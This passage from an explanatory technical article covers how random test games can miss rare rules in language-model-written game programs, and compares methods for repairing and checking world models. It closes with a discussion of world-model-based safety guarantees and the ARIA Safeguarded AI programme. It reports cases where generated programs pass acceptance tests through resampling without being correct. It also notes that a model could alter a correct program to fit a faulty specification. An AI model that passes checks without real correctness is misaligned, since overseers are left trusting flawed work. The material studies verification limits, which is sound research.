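| Complete | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 2.4 points |

None of the nine passing programs in the first row had a sampled game that the rule decided. Ten of the other programs did, and all ten failed. The remaining program failed because it got the basic game wrong. So the test caught the missing rule whenever the rule decided a sampled game. The cost was higher than in the main experiment, perhaps because the generated programs contained other mistakes.

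### The chance of missing a rule

Suppose a rule decides a random game with probability r. One game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all miss it with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253, a sample of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time. About 180 games would bring this below 1%. Multiplying by the cost of playing without the rule gives the expected loss:

expected loss = cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

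At a cost of 9.1 points, the expected loss is about 3.3 points with 40 test games and less than 0.1 with 180.

Changing the move limit makes the rule more or less common in random games. The next table gives Aguilar Martín's results for 40 test games, assuming a loss of 12 points, a round figure based on several measurements.

| Move limit | Random games that the rule decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected loss |
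|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 4.3 points |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 9.2 points |

The table uses the same figure for the harm from the missing rule in every row because competent players reached the limit about equally often whether it was 30, 60 or 100 moves. This may not be true of other rules. The harm also depends on the opponent. Aguilar Martín measured it against one search program, and a stronger player might exploit the missing rule more often or never need to.

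The formula covers only the chance that a sample misses the rule. The earlier experiments showed that a language model may fail to infer an omitted rule even when the sample contains it. A program that lacks the rule should then fail the test, but repeated testing gives it more chances to pass. In some of Aguilar Martín's runs, each repair came with a new sample, and the process stopped as soon as a program passed. One sample of 120 games misses the rule 4.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of seven samples misses it is 28%. Six of 20 programs by the smaller model passed this way without the rule. Reusing the same games avoids this problem but does not increase N.

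More basically, a tester can't know r for a rule that nobody has noticed is missing. The tester can use the formula to calculate that 180 games are enough to test for a rule that decides 2.5% of random games, but not to find out whether the program lacks a rarer one.

Testing the positions that a planner visits is a better use of the specification than adding random games. Aguilar Martín proves that the planner's loss from an error can't exceed the probability that its search consults the model about an affected position during a game. Until that happens, the planner makes the same moves with the faulty model as with the true one. In one run, adding competently played games to the sample lowered the program's measured accuracy from 100% to 99.96%. The acceptance test requires a perfect score, so this drop exposed the problem, but the language model still did not add the missing rule.

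### Errors about hidden information

In games with hidden information, a program can predict every next state correctly and still be wrong about what the players can see. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players. A language model that had not received the rule about the hidden square wrote a program that got every next state right but reported the player's view correctly only 2% of the time. This program would have passed an acceptance test that checks only moves and next states.

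A separate test of the program's inferences can also fail. To show this, Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon, in which each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. A type-0 player must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while a type-1 player must start with 1. Anyone who breaks the pattern loses immediately. After eight moves each, both players guess the other's type, and a player wins by being the only one to guess correctly. The guess should be easy, since a single move reveals a player's type.

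Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty inference function for this game. It is correct for the first 16 moves but reports the opposite type in the final round. A random player has a 1/2 chance of surviving each move, so a random game reaches the final round with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. In 2,000 random games, the test made 8,156 checks and found no mistakes. Two players with the correct function always draw, but a player with the faulty function lost all 1,200 of its games against a player with the correct one.

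Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the error, producing four mismatches in 8,190 checks. These players used the true rules, so the faulty function could not keep them from reaching the final round. A search that followed the longest lines of play first also found the error, after examining 17 states. But Beacon is unusually easy to search because every wrong move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games, the number of lines grows exponentially.

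Random tests can be enough when a game is small. In the three-card poker game described earlier, a player can face only 12 different situations, and even the rarest comes up in 8.3% of random games. Aguilar Martín calculates that 80 random games have at most a 0.3% chance of missing any of them.

For larger games, a test without mismatches still gives a limited guarantee. The earlier calculation for a program finished before the test games also applies here. After N games without a mismatch, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a random game reaches a position where the inference function is wrong is at most

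ε = ln(1/δ) / N

With 2,000 games and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.15%. This assumes that the test detects every error it reaches.

The 0.15% bound applies to random play. It is correct for Beacon, where only 0.0015% of random games reach the error, but competent players reach the error in every game. If players have at most b choices per move and a game lasts d moves, a competent player can reach a position up to bᵈ times as often as a random one. For Beacon, where b is 2 and d is 16, that factor is 65,536. Multiplying the bound by this factor gives a figure far above 100%, so the test guarantees nothing about competent play.

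Drawing half the test games from a competent player gives a useful bound of about 0.3% for that player. The bound does not cover other competent players, who may play differently.

### When the specification is wrong or missing

So far, the tests have relied on a correct specification. Suppose someone writing the rules of the key-and-door game forgets that a player may take the key only once. A model that also lacks this rule then passes every test, while a model that includes it fails because it forbids a move the specification allows. If a language model changes the correct program to pass the test, it will introduce an error.

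Recorded games can expose some mistakes in a specification. If the specification forbids a move in a game recorded as legal, either the specification or the record is wrong. But legal games can't expose a specification or a model whose only mistake is allowing illegal moves. To find that mistake, someone would have to try an illegal move, such as taking the same key twice.

Language models sometimes follow the written rules even when the records contradict them. Aguilar Martín gave Claude Sonnet the incomplete rules of the chess variant, along with examples that contradicted them. In one run, the model discussed the conflicting positions but kept the draw at the move limit because this "already matched the specification". There were only two runs with that model, and neither produced a program with the missing rule.

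Without a specification, researchers could check a rule model and a neural world model against each other. They would generate many sequences of moves, compare which moves each model predicts are legal after each sequence, and investigate any difference. If only one model had learned the move-number shortcut in the key-and-door game, the two would disagree on the sequence *take, open*. Researchers would then have to check the real game to find out which model was right.

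Such a check could be powerful if the models made unrelated mistakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to backup components. If two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, they both fail with probability at most 1/n². Similarly, two game models with independent errors, each wrong in 1% of positions, would both be wrong in 0.01%.

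Models trained on the same traces are unlikely to be independent. If a rule model and a network learn the chess variant from the same 40 random games, there is a 36% chance that none of those games shows the piece-count rule. Aguilar Martín proves that the traces then fit the game equally well with or without the rule. Both models may therefore treat every game that reaches the limit as a draw, in which case they would agree and the check would miss the error.

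If each model learned from its own 40 games, the chance that neither had evidence of the rule would fall to 13%. In another 46% of cases, only one model would have evidence of the rule, and a disagreement could expose the other's mistake. Separate traces would not help if they all had the same gap, such as the missing *take, open* in the key-and-door traces. Researchers do not seem to have measured how many errors this kind of check catches in learned models of games.

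### Repairing a program from recorded play

Recorded play can also replace a specification. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used it to build code world models for seven text environments, including a maze, Wordle, a simulated shop and household tasks. The records contain only what the agent read and did, so the program has to keep its own estimate of anything hidden, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

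A language model writes the first version of the program from up to 60 recorded steps, chosen to include both successful and failed actions. The researchers' software then runs the program on a separate set of traces and collects its wrong predictions as counterexamples. The language model receives a summary of the failures and up to 16 examples, and proposes several corrected programs. The software accepts a correction only if it improves the score on the whole separate set, which guards against corrections that fix the examples but break other predictions. Repairs stop when no proposal improves the score, or after 15 rounds.

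The table shows the total number of errors across the seven environments, for programs by three language models.

| Language model | Errors before repair | Errors after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17,510 | 3,741 | 78.6% |
| Mimo-v2.5 | 15,161 | 4,388 | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6,132 | 5,409 | 11.8% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the small reduction for DeepSeek to the quality of its first programs. Those programs had by far the fewest errors, so there was also less to repair. No program reached zero errors in any environment. With Qwen, the reduction ranged from 99.3% in the science environment to 6.1% in Wordle.

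About half of the remaining errors with Qwen were in the wording of the predicted text, which may not matter for choosing actions. To test this, the researchers gave an agent the program's prediction for each action it was considering. The agent completed 76.4% of tasks with the basic version of PatchWorld. It completed only 72.9% with a version that also looks up exact sentences from the training traces, even though that version predicted the text better.

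An agent without any world model completed 74.4%, so the best program added just two points, about as much as that agent's results varied between runs. Removing repair had a larger effect, lowering success with the sentence-lookup version from 72.9% to 65.0%, which is worse than having no world model.

This method can correct only mistakes that appear in the recorded play. If a rule never applies in that play, the software has no counterexample to give the language model. The software also accepts or rejects each correction based on its overall score, so it may reject one that fixes a rare rule but makes common predictions slightly worse.

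### Using rules to correct a network

*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* combines a network with written rules instead of using one to check the other. The network gives each possible next state a probability p. The rules add up to a score E, which is negative if they count against that state. The system, called NeSyS, then chooses the state with the highest value of

p × exp(γE)

where γ sets the strength of the rules. It is 1 plus the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities, so the rules carry more weight when the network has a strong preference.

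If the network gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1, γ is about 3.2. If the rules then give the wrong answer a score of −1 and the right one 0, the wrong answer's value falls to about 0.04, below the right answer's 0.1, and NeSyS chooses correctly. With γ fixed at 1, the wrong answer's value would be 0.33, and NeSyS would choose it. In the experiments, fixing γ at 1 reduced average accuracy from 82.7% to 70.1% with the Llama network and from 83.7% to 73.9% with Qwen.

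The rules still can't guarantee a correct answer. If they gave the wrong answer a score of only −0.5, its value would be about 0.18, and it would still be chosen. A rule may also be wrong, or two rules may conflict. The researchers describe the rules as a strong but soft penalty.

The system learns its rules from the network's mistakes, then trains the network on every example that no rule covers and a sample of the rest. This reduces the network's training data to 35–60% of the full set. Training them this way makes the rules and the network complementary but less suitable for checking each other, because it does less to make each one correct where the other already is.

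The combined system scored much higher on average than networks trained on all the data without rules, which scored 64.1% with Llama and 68.6% with Qwen. Most of the gain comes from WebShop, where the rules alone already did very well. On the other two environments, the average rose from about 72% to 78% with Llama, but only from about 79% to 80% with Qwen.

NeSyS also did much better than a system that gave the network its rules' results as text, which averaged 49.0% and 56.5%. Small networks often fail to use such text, whereas NeSyS applies the rules directly to the scores. In a small test of actual shopping, its advice raised an agent's average reward from 0.28 to 0.33 over 100 sessions. The researchers selected the rules by how well the rules did on one set of questions and had no second set to check that choice before the final test.

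### Safety guarantees based on a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use explicit world models to make AI systems safe. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not

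The guarantee depends on the world model, so the world model can't be a black box, although the AI itself can. The researchers rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. A program written by a language model could be at level 2 or 3, depending on how thoroughly experts audit it. It could reach level 4 if someone proved that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics.

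A missing rule is a serious problem for this approach. A verifier using the chess program without the piece-count rule might produce a valid proof that a strategy never loses, but the strategy could still lose at the move limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly.

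Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

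The last reply is the strongest. A written assumption is easier to challenge, although readers can still overlook what it omits. The argument about dangerous AI shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or readability. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This avoids the need for precise predictions, but the guarantee fails if someone does something outside the range.

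Including uncertainty also requires estimating it reliably. In their example, the guaranteed probability that a plan is safe falls with each step, just as the chance of an error-free simulation does. In Beacon, an error rate estimated from random games would have been close to zero for a function that lost every game.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such proofs are unlikely to provide strong guarantees about major AI threats in the near term. One of its examples is proving that any given piece of DNA is safe, which might require simulating entire human bodies. A commenter objected that the post attacks a proposal nobody made and ignores the one by Dalrymple and colleagues, which also accepts bounds on probability.

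Even an accurate world model would not be enough to ensure safe decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, notes that unsafe decisions can also result from errors in observations, in planning, or in carrying out plans.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024. The programme, which Dalrymple originally led, was going to develop specialised AI for building world models and proofs. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it was ending this part in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

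The programme revised its plan in May 2026. Ammann, who now directs it, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme had also hoped for international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, but Ammann considers this less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works correctly.

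Software is a sensible place to start because, as with games, people can state exactly what a program should do. Ammann cites an earlier US military project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. However, success with firewalls would be weak evidence about world models learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and a symbolic version of it together, so that a computer can reason about the symbolic version and correct it when it departs from the specification. The proposal is still mostly a plan for future research.

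Ammann expects that as computers take over proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. The programme is developing tools to help them find unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It also plans to monitor systems in use and raise an alarm when events don't match the world model. This could catch a missing rule that no test had triggered, but the warning might come too late, as in the chess variant, where the first sign of trouble would be the result of the game.
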